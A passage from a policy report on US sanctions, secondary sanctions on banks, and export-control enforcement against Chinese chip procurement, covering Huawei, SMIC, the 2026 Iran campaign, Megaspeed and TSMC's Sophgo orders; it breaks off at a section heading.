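Bessent could not carry out part of his threat himself. In November he complained that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed listed for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Rupar, 2026). His own department controls OFAC's lists, so the absence of financial sanctions on Moonshot is harder to blame on Commerce.

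Calls for penalties have continued. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed much of China's apparent progress in AI to capabilities taken from American models and recommended penalizing those responsible.

### Blocking Huawei or SMIC

The first Trump administration considered putting Huawei on the SDN List in 2019. Reuters reported that December that the National Security Council had drafted a plan to do so, and that officials had shelved it in favour of the Entity List. Two later bills did not become law. The NETWORKS Act, which Senator Cotton and Representative Mike Gallagher backed in 2020, aimed to cut Huawei off from American banks. Representative Andy Barr's Chinese Military and Surveillance Company Sanctions Act of 2023 would have extended blocking to a wider group of firms.

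The demand returned in September 2023, after Huawei released the Mate60 Pro with its SMIC-made processor. Gallagher, Michael McCaul and other House Republicans called for "full blocking sanctions" on both companies. They were exasperated by the licences BIS had granted to the firms' suppliers.

Blocking would close some of the gaps in the export rules. A Japanese or Dutch company can service SMIC's machines without a US licence if its parts and engineers fall outside the EAR. If SMIC were on the SDN List, the company would have to reconsider, since it needs dollars, American customers and American staff. OFAC's 50 percent rule would also cover most of a listed firm's subsidiaries at once. Patrick McHenry, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee in 2023, preferred Treasury sanctions on named Chinese firms to broad limits on American investment in whole industries.

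Washington would not necessarily need a new law. The President could declare a new emergency under IEEPA or build on an existing one. The COINS Act, the December 2025 law on outbound investment, also allows him to block firms with significant operations in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors.

The case against listing firms like Huawei and SMIC rests largely on what happened with Rusal. Telecoms operators in Europe, Africa and the Gulf run networks on Huawei equipment that needs constant maintenance, and many would have trouble paying for that maintenance if Huawei were listed. SMIC makes older types of chips for cars and household appliances, and earned about an eighth of its 2024 revenue from American customers. OFAC could license some of this trade, as it did with Rusal, but every exemption would leave the listed firm with more of its business.

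Huawei might also withstand a block better than Rusal did. About 71 percent of its 2024 revenue came from China, where its customers pay in yuan. Jack Lew, President Obama's Treasury secretary, warned more generally in 2016 that overusing sanctions could drive business away from the American financial system. A block on Huawei would give dozens of countries a practical reason to set up yuan payments.

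*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration was holding back the approved Entity List entries for DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid friction with China. Given Beijing's likely reaction, an administration that won't publish those entries is unlikely to try something much harsher against Huawei.

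If Washington decided to block either SMIC or Huawei, the case for blocking SMIC looks stronger. SMIC depends on foreign machines and the engineers who maintain them, so a block would directly disrupt its production, and most of its customers are in China. If Huawei were blocked instead, much of the immediate damage would fall on foreign telecoms operators, and SMIC would still make Huawei's AI chips.

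## How secondary sanctions press foreign banks and traders

If the United States blocked SMIC, it would have to threaten a Malaysian bank with secondary sanctions to stop the bank from sending yuan to SMIC. It has made such threats mostly over Iran, Russia and North Korea.

### From trigger to penalty

Each secondary sanctions programme is based on a statute or executive order that defines the punishable conduct. Banks usually risk sanctions for a "significant transaction" involving a target, while traders often risk them for "material support", which can mean money, goods, technology or services. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Treasury Launches Operation Economic Outcast Against Iran* (2026) warned that companies could lose all access to the American financial system if they knowingly made significant transactions in certain Iranian industries.

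OFAC has no dollar threshold for what counts as "significant". Under its Iran regulations, it considers the size and number of the transactions, whether managers knew about them, and whether anyone tried to hide them. Traders can be listed over small sums. In August 2026, OFAC listed Sweet Ocean, a Hong Kong company that had sourced laser optics for an Iranian military university. It also listed four Hong Kong firms that had each sent Sweet Ocean's network only tens of thousands of dollars, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*.

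The Treasury often warns a bank, by private letter or in a public alert to all banks, before penalizing it. If the bank then drops the customer, the Treasury gets what it wants without disrupting payments for the bank's other customers.

OFAC can penalize a foreign bank by making US banks close or restrict its correspondent accounts, or it can go further and put the bank on the SDN List.

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) can also close a foreign bank's correspondent accounts by finding that the bank is a money-laundering concern. The Treasury did this in 2005 to Banco Delta Asia, a Macau bank that had served North Korean agencies. The action froze $25 million in North Korean assets, according to *China’s Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (Ayres and Tsering, 2025), a staff paper for a congressional commission.

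### The bank's calculation

A bank that cares only about profit will comply when

p × L > π

Here p is the bank's estimate of the probability that the trade will lead to a sanction, L is the profit it would lose if it lost its dollar business, and π is its profit from the trade. The break-even probability is π/L. If p is higher than that, the bank should drop the customer.

If three banks each handle $500 million a year in payments for a sanctioned buyer, each earns $5 million a year before costs at a 1 percent fee and $60 million at a 12 percent fee.

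| | Large international bank | Regional bank with many exporters | Small local bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual profit from dollar business (L) | $5 billion | $100 million | $2 million |
| Break-even probability at a 1 percent fee | 0.1 percent | 5 percent | None: the trade always pays |
| Break-even probability at a 12 percent fee | 1.2 percent | 60 percent | None: the trade always pays |

The large bank should refuse the business if it thinks the chance of a sanction is above one in a thousand, but the small bank should accept it even if a sanction is certain, because it would lose $2 million and keep $5 million.

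I chose 12 percent for the higher fee because Ayres and Tsering report that commissions on payments between Russia and China reached that level in 2024.

Fees rise as cautious banks leave, which gives the remaining banks more reason to handle the trade. If the regional bank in the table put the risk at 20 percent, it would refuse the trade for a 1 percent fee but accept it for a 12 percent fee.

The formula needs some adjustment for real banks. A sanction can last for years, which raises L. A small bank may also lose the larger banks it depends on, because they have their own dollar business to protect. For the largest banks, p is probably lower, since cutting one off would hurt thousands of customers, some of them American, who had nothing to do with the target.

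Traders face a similar choice. A refinery that buys 50,000 barrels of Iranian oil a day at $10 below the market price saves about $180 million a year. If it sells only in China and pays in yuan, an SDN listing may cost it less than it saves.

### Executive Order 14114

The closest precedent for chips is Executive Order 14114, which President Biden signed on December 22, 2023 to stop Russia's arms makers from buying foreign parts. A US official quoted by The Moscow Times (2023) said that Russia was using small firms to get microelectronics and machine tools, but that "all of these companies still have to use the financial system".

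The order lets OFAC penalize a foreign bank for a significant transaction, or any service, involving Russia's military-industrial base. LexBlog's *Executive Order Imposes New Russia Sanctions for Foreign Financial Institutions* (2024) lists keeping accounts, transferring money and financing trade as examples of such services. The Russian customer need not be on any list if it operates in a covered sector. The lawyer Jordan Mallory lists technology, defence, construction, aerospace and manufacturing among these sectors.

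Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* points out that the order, unlike many others, allows sanctions on a bank even if it did not act "knowingly". OFAC therefore expected banks to investigate. Export Compliance Daily's *US Issues Russia Sanctions EO, Due Diligence Expectations for Financial Institutions* (2023) describes questionnaires for customers who trade in critical goods and restrictions on the accounts of the riskiest customers.

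OFAC named 29 such goods in eight categories, according to JD Supra. They included certain electronic test equipment and materials for making semiconductors. Finished chips are on a separate list of 50 items, the Common High Priority List, which the United States drew up with the European Union, Britain and Japan. Its top tier covers processors, memory chips, amplifiers and other integrated circuits. Russia's weapons makers mostly want ordinary commercial chips of these kinds, not the processors that train AI models.

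### Chinese banks and Russian trade after the order

Chinese banks reacted within weeks of Biden's sanctions order. Ukrinform's *Chinese banks tighten restrictions on Russia after Biden's sanctions order* cites a Bloomberg report that at least two had ordered audits of their Russian business. Banks also planned to stop serving Russia's military-industrial complex in any currency.

In February 2024 Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, which many Russian importers used, told customers it was ending its Russian business. The bank is small, but it is based in Yiwu, a wholesale centre whose exporters sell worldwide, so it resembles the regional bank in the table more than the small local one.

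Ayres and Tsering report that by early 2024 China and Russia were settling over 90 percent of this trade in yuan or roubles. The threat of secondary sanctions still worked because the banks stood to lose their dollar business with other customers.

According to Chinese customs data, China's exports to Russia grew by 47 percent in 2023 and by about 12 percent in the first two months of 2024, but in March they were about 16 percent lower than a year earlier. Over the whole of 2024 they grew by only 4 percent. The banks probably caused much of the drop in March, but less of the slowdown over the year, since Chinese carmakers had already taken most of the market that Western brands had left.

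In June 2024 OFAC widened the definition of the military-industrial base to include everyone blocked under its main Russia programme, among them Russia's largest banks. According to Ayres and Tsering, trade fell steeply for three weeks that August as Chinese banks cancelled or paused Russian transactions en masse.

Trade between China and Russia still reached $245 billion in 2024, slightly more than the year before and twice the 2020 figure. Chinese customs recorded more than $300 million a month in exports of high-priority items to Russia that year. The order made these purchases slower and more expensive, but there is little sign that it deprived Russia of parts for long.

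Sanctioned Russian banks helped repair the payment system by setting up a network known as the "China Track", which was in place by April 2025. It sends money through banks in countries friendly to Russia and offsets payments in opposite directions. If Russian importers owe 10 billion yuan and Chinese importers owe 9 billion, only 1 billion has to cross the border. Ayres and Tsering put the minimum extra cost at 0.5 to 1 percent, far below the 12 percent that some importers paid in 2024.

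Washington carried out few of its threats. In January 2025 OFAC blocked Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan for helping a Russian defence bank evade sanctions, but as of November 2025 it had not sanctioned any Chinese bank over payments for Russia. The European Union, however, sanctioned two small Chinese banks near the Russian border in July 2025. One of them, Heihe Rural Commercial Bank, reportedly stopped taking payments from Russia, and other Chinese banks paused their business with it. Sanctions can therefore hurt even a bank with almost no foreign business if its Chinese partners fear sanctions themselves.

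Oil buyers divided along similar lines. When OFAC sanctioned the Russian oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil in October 2025, China's largest state oil companies immediately suspended seaborne purchases of Russian oil. Ayres and Tsering cite an estimated drop of 400,000 barrels a day, including cuts by smaller refineries. They say this is up to 45 percent of China's Russian oil imports, but it is only about 18 percent of the 2.2 million barrels a day they give for 2024. The effect of an earlier round of sanctions, in January 2025, had faded within months. The state company Sinopec resumed buying in April, and imports rose by nearly 10 percent from the first quarter to the second.

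### Bank of Kunlun

In July 2012 the Treasury barred US banks from holding correspondent accounts for Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank that had provided significant services to several sanctioned Iranian banks. Kunlun belonged to China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), a state oil company that was buying Iranian crude.

The trade continued after the penalty. Kunlun had no dollar business left to lose, so it became a natural place to concentrate Iranian payments, which China's larger banks avoided. Ayres and Tsering conclude that China appears to have isolated parts of its banking system in this way to handle business with Iran.

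Kunlun did yield to some pressure. In October 2018, shortly before the United States restored its oil sanctions on Iran, Reuters reported that the bank was telling clients it would stop handling Iranian payments. It later resumed a limited service for humanitarian and other permitted trade. Its owner, CNPC, still did a great deal of business in dollars, which may explain the retreat. If so, a bank's L should include what its owner could lose.

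### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The Treasury put pressure on Chinese banks again during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. On April 15, Bessent said it had sent letters to two of them, which he did not name. He said that if the Treasury could prove that Iranian money was flowing through their accounts, "we are willing to put on secondary sanctions", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Bessent Says Chinese Banks Warned About Iran Sanctions Risk* (2026).

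Nine days later OFAC put Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian on the SDN List. The plant is the second-largest of China's independent refineries, known as "teapots", and can process about 400,000 barrels a day. In *Economic Fury Targets Global Network Fueling Iran’s Oil Trade and Shadow Fleet*, the U.S. Treasury accused the refinery of buying billions of dollars' worth of Iranian oil, including some from the sales arm of Iran's armed forces. OFAC had already listed four smaller teapots.

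On April 28, in OFAC's *Sanctions Risk of Dealing with Teapot Oil Refineries* (2026), the Treasury warned banks in the United States and abroad to avoid transactions with the five listed refineries and any other teapots that might be importing Iranian oil. A cautious bank could comply only by investigating every teapot it served or dropping them all.

Hengli denied ever trading with Iran and said its suppliers had guaranteed the origin of their crude. Its shares fell by the 10 percent daily limit the next trading day, according to Yicai's *China’s Hengli Sinks by Limit Despite Denying US’ Allegations*. But the refinery kept running. Caixin Global's *Hengli Petrochemical Denies Iran Links After US Sanctions Refining Unit* (2026) reported that the refinery paid in yuan and held more than three months of crude. Beijing also forbade compliance with the US sanctions on the refinery, so a Chinese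 bank that dropped Hengli risked punishment at home.

On August 24 Bessent launched a broader campaign, Operation Economic Outcast. OFAC listed nearly 60 people, companies and ships that day, including several in mainland China and Hong Kong. It also declared that anyone operating in five more sectors of Iran's economy could face sanctions. One of these is technology, which adds to the risk for Chinese companies that supply Iran's technology industry. The added risk may be small in practice, because foreigners could already be listed for virtually any dealings with Iran, according to Miller & Chevalier.

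The first banks to come under pressure were not Chinese:

- **Banque Misr:** On August 28 FinCEN proposed closing US correspondent accounts to five branches of this Egyptian bank in the United Arab Emirates. Debevoise's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) reports that FinCEN had traced about $1.8 billion through them from more than 100 suspected Iranian front companies.
- **Golden Global:** In early September OFAC sanctioned this Turkish bank. The Associated Press (2026) reported the Treasury's accusation that it helped Iran move oil revenue from China to Turkey and turn it into cash and gold.
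- **VTB:** On September 14 OFAC sanctioned this Russian bank for helping Iran evade sanctions. VTB had already lost access to dollars over the invasion of Ukraine, so the main effect was on others: The Jerusalem Post's *US Treasury sanctions Russia's VTB bank, accuses it of Iran deals* reported that foreign banks dealing with it could now face penalties.

Large Chinese banks had escaped sanctions as of late August. *The U.S. declared an 'onslaught' on Iran. China's banks got a pass* (Tang and Amiri, 2026) says the likely reason is that Trump was preparing to host Xi Jinping and wanted to preserve the trade truce. The US campaign against Iran continued into the winter with no announced action against a large Chinese bank. On November 23, OFAC sanctioned more than two dozen Iranian exchange houses, front companies and individuals, according to Xinhua's *U.S. imposes sanctions on shadow banking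 networks linked to Iran* (2026).

The effect of the financial pressure is hard to measure, partly because the US Navy was also blockading Iran. In November, the U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Corrupt Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran’s Oil Sector* stated that no Iranian oil was at sea outside the blockade. Washington also changed its own policy during the year. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Escalation Targets Third Countries Supporting Iran Trade* explains that Washington licensed sales of Iranian oil for a time as part of a ceasefire, then revoked the licence when the ceasefire collapsed.

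### Payments outside the dollar

China's main alternative to dollar clearing is CIPS, its yuan payment system. At the end of August 2025, CIPS had 176 direct participants and 1,552 indirect ones, which connect through a direct participant. It handled about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, or roughly $100 billion per working day. CHIPS, the private dollar clearing house in New York, handles nearly $2 trillion a day.

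Paying through CIPS does not remove the threat of secondary sanctions, because most of its direct participants are large banks that also do business in dollars. Beijing seems aware of this. Russia has asked it to connect CIPS to the Russian messaging system, but Ayres and Tsering report that Beijing has refused because of the sanctions risk.

The seller also has to find a use for the yuan. Iran earned about $53 billion from oil sales to China in 2023 but imported only $10 billion in Chinese goods. That left it with about $43 billion in yuan, most of which it probably needed to convert. The exchange houses and banks that do the conversion are exposed to US sanctions, and OFAC has pursued them throughout 2026.

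Other routes avoid CIPS or the large banks, but each has its own limits:

| Route | Known scale | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small banks with no US business | No reliable total | Larger Chinese banks may stop dealing with them |
| Oil for infrastructure, through the Chinese institution Chuxin | About $8.4 billion in 2024 | Iran receives construction work, not money |
| Direct barter, such as Chinese cars for Russian grain | No reliable total | Each side must want what the other has |
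| Cryptocurrency | No reliable total | Unstable prices and too few buyers for large sums |

The Chuxin arrangement is the largest of these with a published figure. Chinese oil buyers pay Chuxin, which then pays Chinese contractors to build infrastructure in Iran. For smaller deals, S&P Global quotes a trader who says Iranian suppliers prefer cryptocurrency and offer a discount for it. The discount covers only the extra fees that arise because China bans cryptocurrency and buyers need an agent abroad.

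Some banks also clear dollars in Hong Kong, through a local system that processed about $60 billion a day in 2023. US regulators have a limited view of these payments as they happen. But the participating banks must comply with US sanctions, and the balances eventually settle through HSBC in New York, so banks that use the system are still part of the dollar system.

### No programme for China's own chip purchases

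No secondary sanctions programme publicly in force in early December 2026 covers China's purchases of advanced chips for its own use. Executive Order 14114 would apply if a bank financed a sale of chips to a Russian arms maker, and the Iran programmes would apply if the chips went to Iran. Neither applies to a bank that helps Tencent or Zhipu pay for Nvidia processors to use in China.

The Hong Kong Autonomy Act of 2020 allows the US to sanction foreign banks that do significant business with people who have undermined Hong Kong's autonomy, but the law is unrelated to chips.

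The EAR forbid anyone, including a bank, to finance an item subject to them while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. BIS reminded banks of this in October 2024. A Singaporean bank that knowingly financed a smuggled shipment of Nvidia chips could therefore be breaking US law. But the rule gives banks less reason to investigate than Executive Order 14114 does, because a bank breaks it only if it knew about the violation.

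The President could probably use IEEPA to create a secondary sanctions programme for chips, modelled on the Russia order. The programme might expose any bank that handled a significant transaction for a listed Chinese chip firm to sanctions.

### From oil and Russian trade to chips

Such a programme would work best on payments that leave China. Resellers of Nvidia servers in Singapore or Malaysia need banks, and the main banks there have large dollar businesses. Experience with the Russia sanctions suggests that many of these banks would drop a suspicious reseller after a warning, before OFAC had penalized anyone. Foreign companies that service SMIC's machines would probably be just as cautious.

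Higher costs alone would achieve much less. Iran sells its oil at $10 to $30 a barrel below the world price, so sanctions reduce the income Washington wants to limit. With chips, China is the buyer, and an AI developer that can't get enough computing power might readily pay an extra 12 percent. Russia's arms makers kept buying parts on similar terms. Delays would matter less too, because a data centre can use the same processors for years, whereas a refinery needs new crude every day.

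Chip shipments are also harder for a bank to recognize than oil shipments. Satellites can follow an oil tanker, but a few hundred AI servers can travel as ordinary air freight, and the invoice may not show their final destination. A nervous bank might refuse all electronics payments. China imported about $386 billion worth of chips in 2024, more than three times the value of everything it exported to Russia, so a repeat of the August 2024 freeze would hurt Samsung, SK Hynix and many American suppliers.

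The biggest difference from the Russian case concerns payments inside China, because Beijing tolerated its banks' retreat from Russia but would be far less likely to let them drop SMIC, its most important chipmaker. Even China's largest banks would have a commercial reason to drop SMIC if they took the threat of sanctions seriously, since no single customer is worth as much to them as their dollar business. But Beijing could order them to keep SMIC as a customer, or move SMIC's accounts to a bank with no American business, as it did when it routed Iranian payments through Bank of Kunlun.

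Chinese banks would also have reason to doubt the threat. Sanctions experts told Raufoglu, in *What If China Doesn't Play Ball?*, that the Iran campaign could succeed only if Washington backed its threats with action. In the following months, Washington penalized smaller or already isolated banks, even though it was at war with Iran. A large Chinese bank would probably conclude that it was even less likely to lose its dollar accounts over chips than over Iran. It might still comply because it has so much to lose, but more out of caution than because of Washington's enforcement record.

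## Front companies and resale through third countries

Chip suppliers, like banks, often cannot be sure that the company ordering a shipment is the one that will use it. An Entity List entry works only if suppliers know, or could have found out, that a listed firm is behind an order. Listed firms therefore have good reason to buy through someone else, as do unlisted Chinese firms that want chips they cannot buy under the country-wide control.

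American charging documents and official statements describe three kinds of intermediaries. Some buy AI chips or servers in a third country and resell them to China. Some buy chipmaking equipment and pass it on to a listed factory. Others order chips from a foreign foundry and hide the real customer. Foundry orders may have brought China more AI processors than resale, although resale gets most of the attention.

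### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power for AI, was once among Nvidia's largest customers. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate it. In his press release, published by swark.today as *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025), he called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government, and said it had recently bought billions of dollars' worth of American chips.

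Some of the money came from Alibaba. Its Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions, then about six months old, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024. On June 18 Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance, according to Bloomberg's reporting as summarised in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment was a deposit on computing power Alibaba was going to rent from Megaspeed. Small cloud companies often wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips.

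The deposit helps explain how a little-known company could afford so many chips, but it is not evidence that any of them went to China. Alibaba could have used them remotely while they stayed in Southeast Asia, which raises separate legal questions about renting chips abroad.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the case in a joint statement dated November 16. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported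 that Commerce had paused its own inquiry.

The case became a public scandal in November 2026. Pereira reports in *US Blacklists Megaspeed Over AI Chip Diversion and Security Concerns* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after admitting to affairs, including one with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Reuters could not verify the spying allegation, and China has called it groundless. On November 23, hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, Commerce released its decision to add Megaspeed to the Entity List.

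BIS listed seven entities: three Megaspeed companies, their owner Swiftdata, the Malaysian firms Speedmatrix and MSFusion, and Apex. It alleged a risk of diversion rather than proven diversion. Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" because Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions" (Liang 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). Alibaba promised to pursue every legal avenue. Even if its denial is true, the listing could still be lawful, because the End-User Review Committee may act on a significant risk alone.

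The scope of the listing is also disputed. Pereira reports that McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that BIS had left out the footnote that extends an entry to more foreign-made goods. A BIS spokesperson rejected his reading and said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. BIS seems to be right about AI chips, because a separate foreign direct product rule already covers them worldwide. But without the footnote, a foreign company can probably still sell Megaspeed ordinary goods such as memory chips or network switches, if they are foreign-made and contain little or no controlled American content.

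### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, responded the next day that "We do not enforce America's export controls", according to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026). He added that Singapore did not want companies to use the country to get round them. His government helps American officials carry out checks and investigates breaches of its own laws. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) confirmed that the government was still investigating Megaspeed.

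Singapore had already used its own laws this way in February 2025, when prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The transactions under investigation were worth about $390 million.

Trade figures are a poor guide to how many chips are in Singapore. Wong said in CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026) that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore are transshipped.

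Malaysia's trade ministry went further, saying that every data-centre operator in the country would receive a notice advising against hosting the seven entities, leasing them space or providing them with services (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). An Entity List entry restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, but not the rental of floor space, so the notice adds to the pressure on Megaspeed. The ministry is also working with customs officers to find out whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips, and it plans a law requiring data centres to disclose their operators, largest customers and imports of AI processors.

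The ministry also corrected a mistake in the US list. BIS had entered PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but the company is Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary and is not registered in Malaysia.

Both governments have reason to cooperate. BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), tightened licensing for advanced chips in five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. In it, the agency warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system.

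### Smuggling prosecutions

The joint statement on Megaspeed counted 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The cases vary enormously in size.

In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people over exports of Nvidia processors to China. According to the indictment, a Tampa company presented itself as a real-estate business but bought chips for customers in China. Prosecutors say that 400 A100 chips reached China through Malaysia, and that law enforcement disrupted later attempts to send ten supercomputers containing H100 chips and 50 separate H200s.

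The next month, prosecutors in Texas announced a much larger case. Hao Global, a Houston-area company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling offences. Prosecutors said the two had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

In March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including one of its founders. The prosecutors alleged that a Southeast Asian company acting as a front for customers in China had bought about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Supermicro was not a defendant.

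If the Manhattan allegations are true, the servers sent to China in those few weeks were worth more than three times everything in the Texas case. Prosecutors could therefore win many convictions and still miss most of the trade. They also have trouble reaching the Chinese buyers, who are beyond the jurisdiction of American courts unless they travel abroad.

The Departments of Commerce and Justice also claimed an "eighteen-fold increase" in monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration. The basis for this figure is unclear. Eighteen times Seagate's 2023 penalty alone would be $5.4 billion, far more than the Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch settlements combined.

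### How many chips get through

Three estimates from 2025 and 2026 measure the trade in different ways.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, drew on press accounts of smuggling and signs of a resale market in China. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* examined sales contracts and company filings and talked to people involved in the deals. The research group Epoch AI estimated total smuggled computing power in 2026, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same performance).

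| Estimate | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand; median 140,000 |
| *Financial Times* | Nvidia chips sold in China over three months in 2025 | At least $1 billion worth |
| Epoch AI | All smuggled computing power through the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents; median 660,000 |

These figures are closer than they first appear. The *Financial Times* reported that a server with eight B200 chips cost about $489,000 in China. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. Each B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s on BIS's performance score, so this is roughly 37,000 H100-equivalents in three months, or 150,000 a year. Epoch AI's median works out to a little over 200,000 a year if smuggling began when the controls did, in October 2022.

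A reasonable guess is that smugglers were bringing the equivalent of 100,000 to 300,000 H100s into China each year by 2025, though the true figure could be well outside that range. All three estimates are based on smuggling that has been discovered, and successful smugglers are the least likely to be discovered. Reporters could also count the same shipment twice when it passes between brokers.

The guilty pleas in Texas are evidence that AI chips have been diverted. Jensen Huang had said in May 2025, before the pleas, that there was no such evidence.

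### Buying machines for SMIC

On September 12, 2025, BIS listed two Chinese companies, GMC Semiconductor Technology (Wuxi) and Jicun Semiconductor Technology, for acquiring American chipmaking equipment for SMIC. TMTPost identifies the customers as two SMIC subsidiaries in Beijing, both already on the Entity List.

A front company that buys equipment can operate entirely inside China. A supplier may not need a licence to ship a less advanced machine to an unlisted Chinese company. That company needs a licence to pass the machine on to a listed factory, even one nearby, but customs officers don't see the transfer because it doesn't cross a border. BIS can inspect equipment in China only with the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation.

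Machines are still harder to hide than AI chips because they are large, there are far fewer of them, and the manufacturer often sends its own engineers to install and maintain them. An engineer who arrives at an SMIC factory to service a machine sold to GMC would have good reason to ask questions. The manufacturer has fewer chances to notice the resale of spare parts, second-hand machines and tools that Chinese technicians can maintain.

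### Sophgo's orders at TSMC

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and found a chip made by TSMC, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei. Reuters reported that TSMC had traced a matching design to orders from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the cryptocurrency-equipment maker Bitmain, and had stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

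The following month the Commerce Department sent TSMC an "is informed" letter, which led it to stop making certain advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List.

By then Huawei had a large supply. Government officials told CSIS in early 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies, the pieces of silicon that do the processing, and that Huawei had them all. A 910B uses one die and the newer 910C uses two, so this was enough for about 1 million 910Cs if every die worked. Even allowing for defects and the 910C's somewhat lower speed, that is several times Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024.

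TSMC was in a difficult position because a foundry receives a design, not a finished, labeled product. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that foundries had to rely largely on customers' statements about how a chip would perform.

BIS had given foundries a warning sign to look for, which was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the agency conceded that this was not enough. Some chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the control limits, and a customer could have another company combine the foundry's chips into a more powerful product. Some contracts also did not let foundries examine the details of a design.

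### The foundry due-diligence rule

The January 2025 rule reversed the starting assumption. When a foundry makes a logic chip at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, it must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip and needs a licence. BIS provided three main ways to overcome this presumption:

1. The designer is on a BIS list of approved companies or meets the conditions to be an "authorized" designer.
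2. The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that it has fewer transistors than the limit, normally 30 billion.
3. A packaging company approved by BIS confirms the transistor count.

To be authorised, a designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of the allied countries that BIS specifies, and must not have a parent headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It must also give the foundry information about itself and its orders, which the foundry reports to BIS.

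The transistor count is a cruder measure than performance, but a foundry or packager can check it. A foundry may have no good way to disprove a customer's claim that a chip is a video processor, but it is harder for the customer to misstate how many transistors are on the finished chip.

Sophgo would have had difficulty under this rule. It was based in China, so it could not have been an authorised designer. If TSMC had shipped unpackaged dies for assembly in China, neither of the other two routes would have been available.

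The rules still left a gap for small designers in third countries. ETNews (2026), a Korean technology newspaper, reports concern that a Chinese-funded company in Southeast Asia could divide a design into chips that each stayed below the limit. In November 2026 BIS closed the two transistor-count routes to designers based in or controlled from China and other countries of concern, and to those in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the change depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located.

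| Designer of an advanced logic chip, not yet approved by BIS | January 2025 | After November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| German company | Can qualify as authorised, or use a transistor count | Same routes, but must apply for approval to keep its authorised status after this year |
| Independent Singaporean company | Can use a transistor count | Needs BIS approval or a licence |
| Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group | Can use a transistor count | Needs BIS approval or a licence |

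The middle row shows the most obvious drawback. A Singaporean company that designs small, harmless chips now has to apply to the US government before Samsung or TSMC can make them. ETNews reports that Korean companies expect to suffer too, because Samsung and five other Korean firms are among the 24 packaging companies whose checks BIS accepts.

BIS has also struggled to keep up with the applications. In April 2026 it moved the designers' deadline from April 13 to December 31, partly to give itself more time to process applications, according to its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). A designer that applies can remain authorised for up to 180 days after the deadline while it waits for a decision.

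### A small agency

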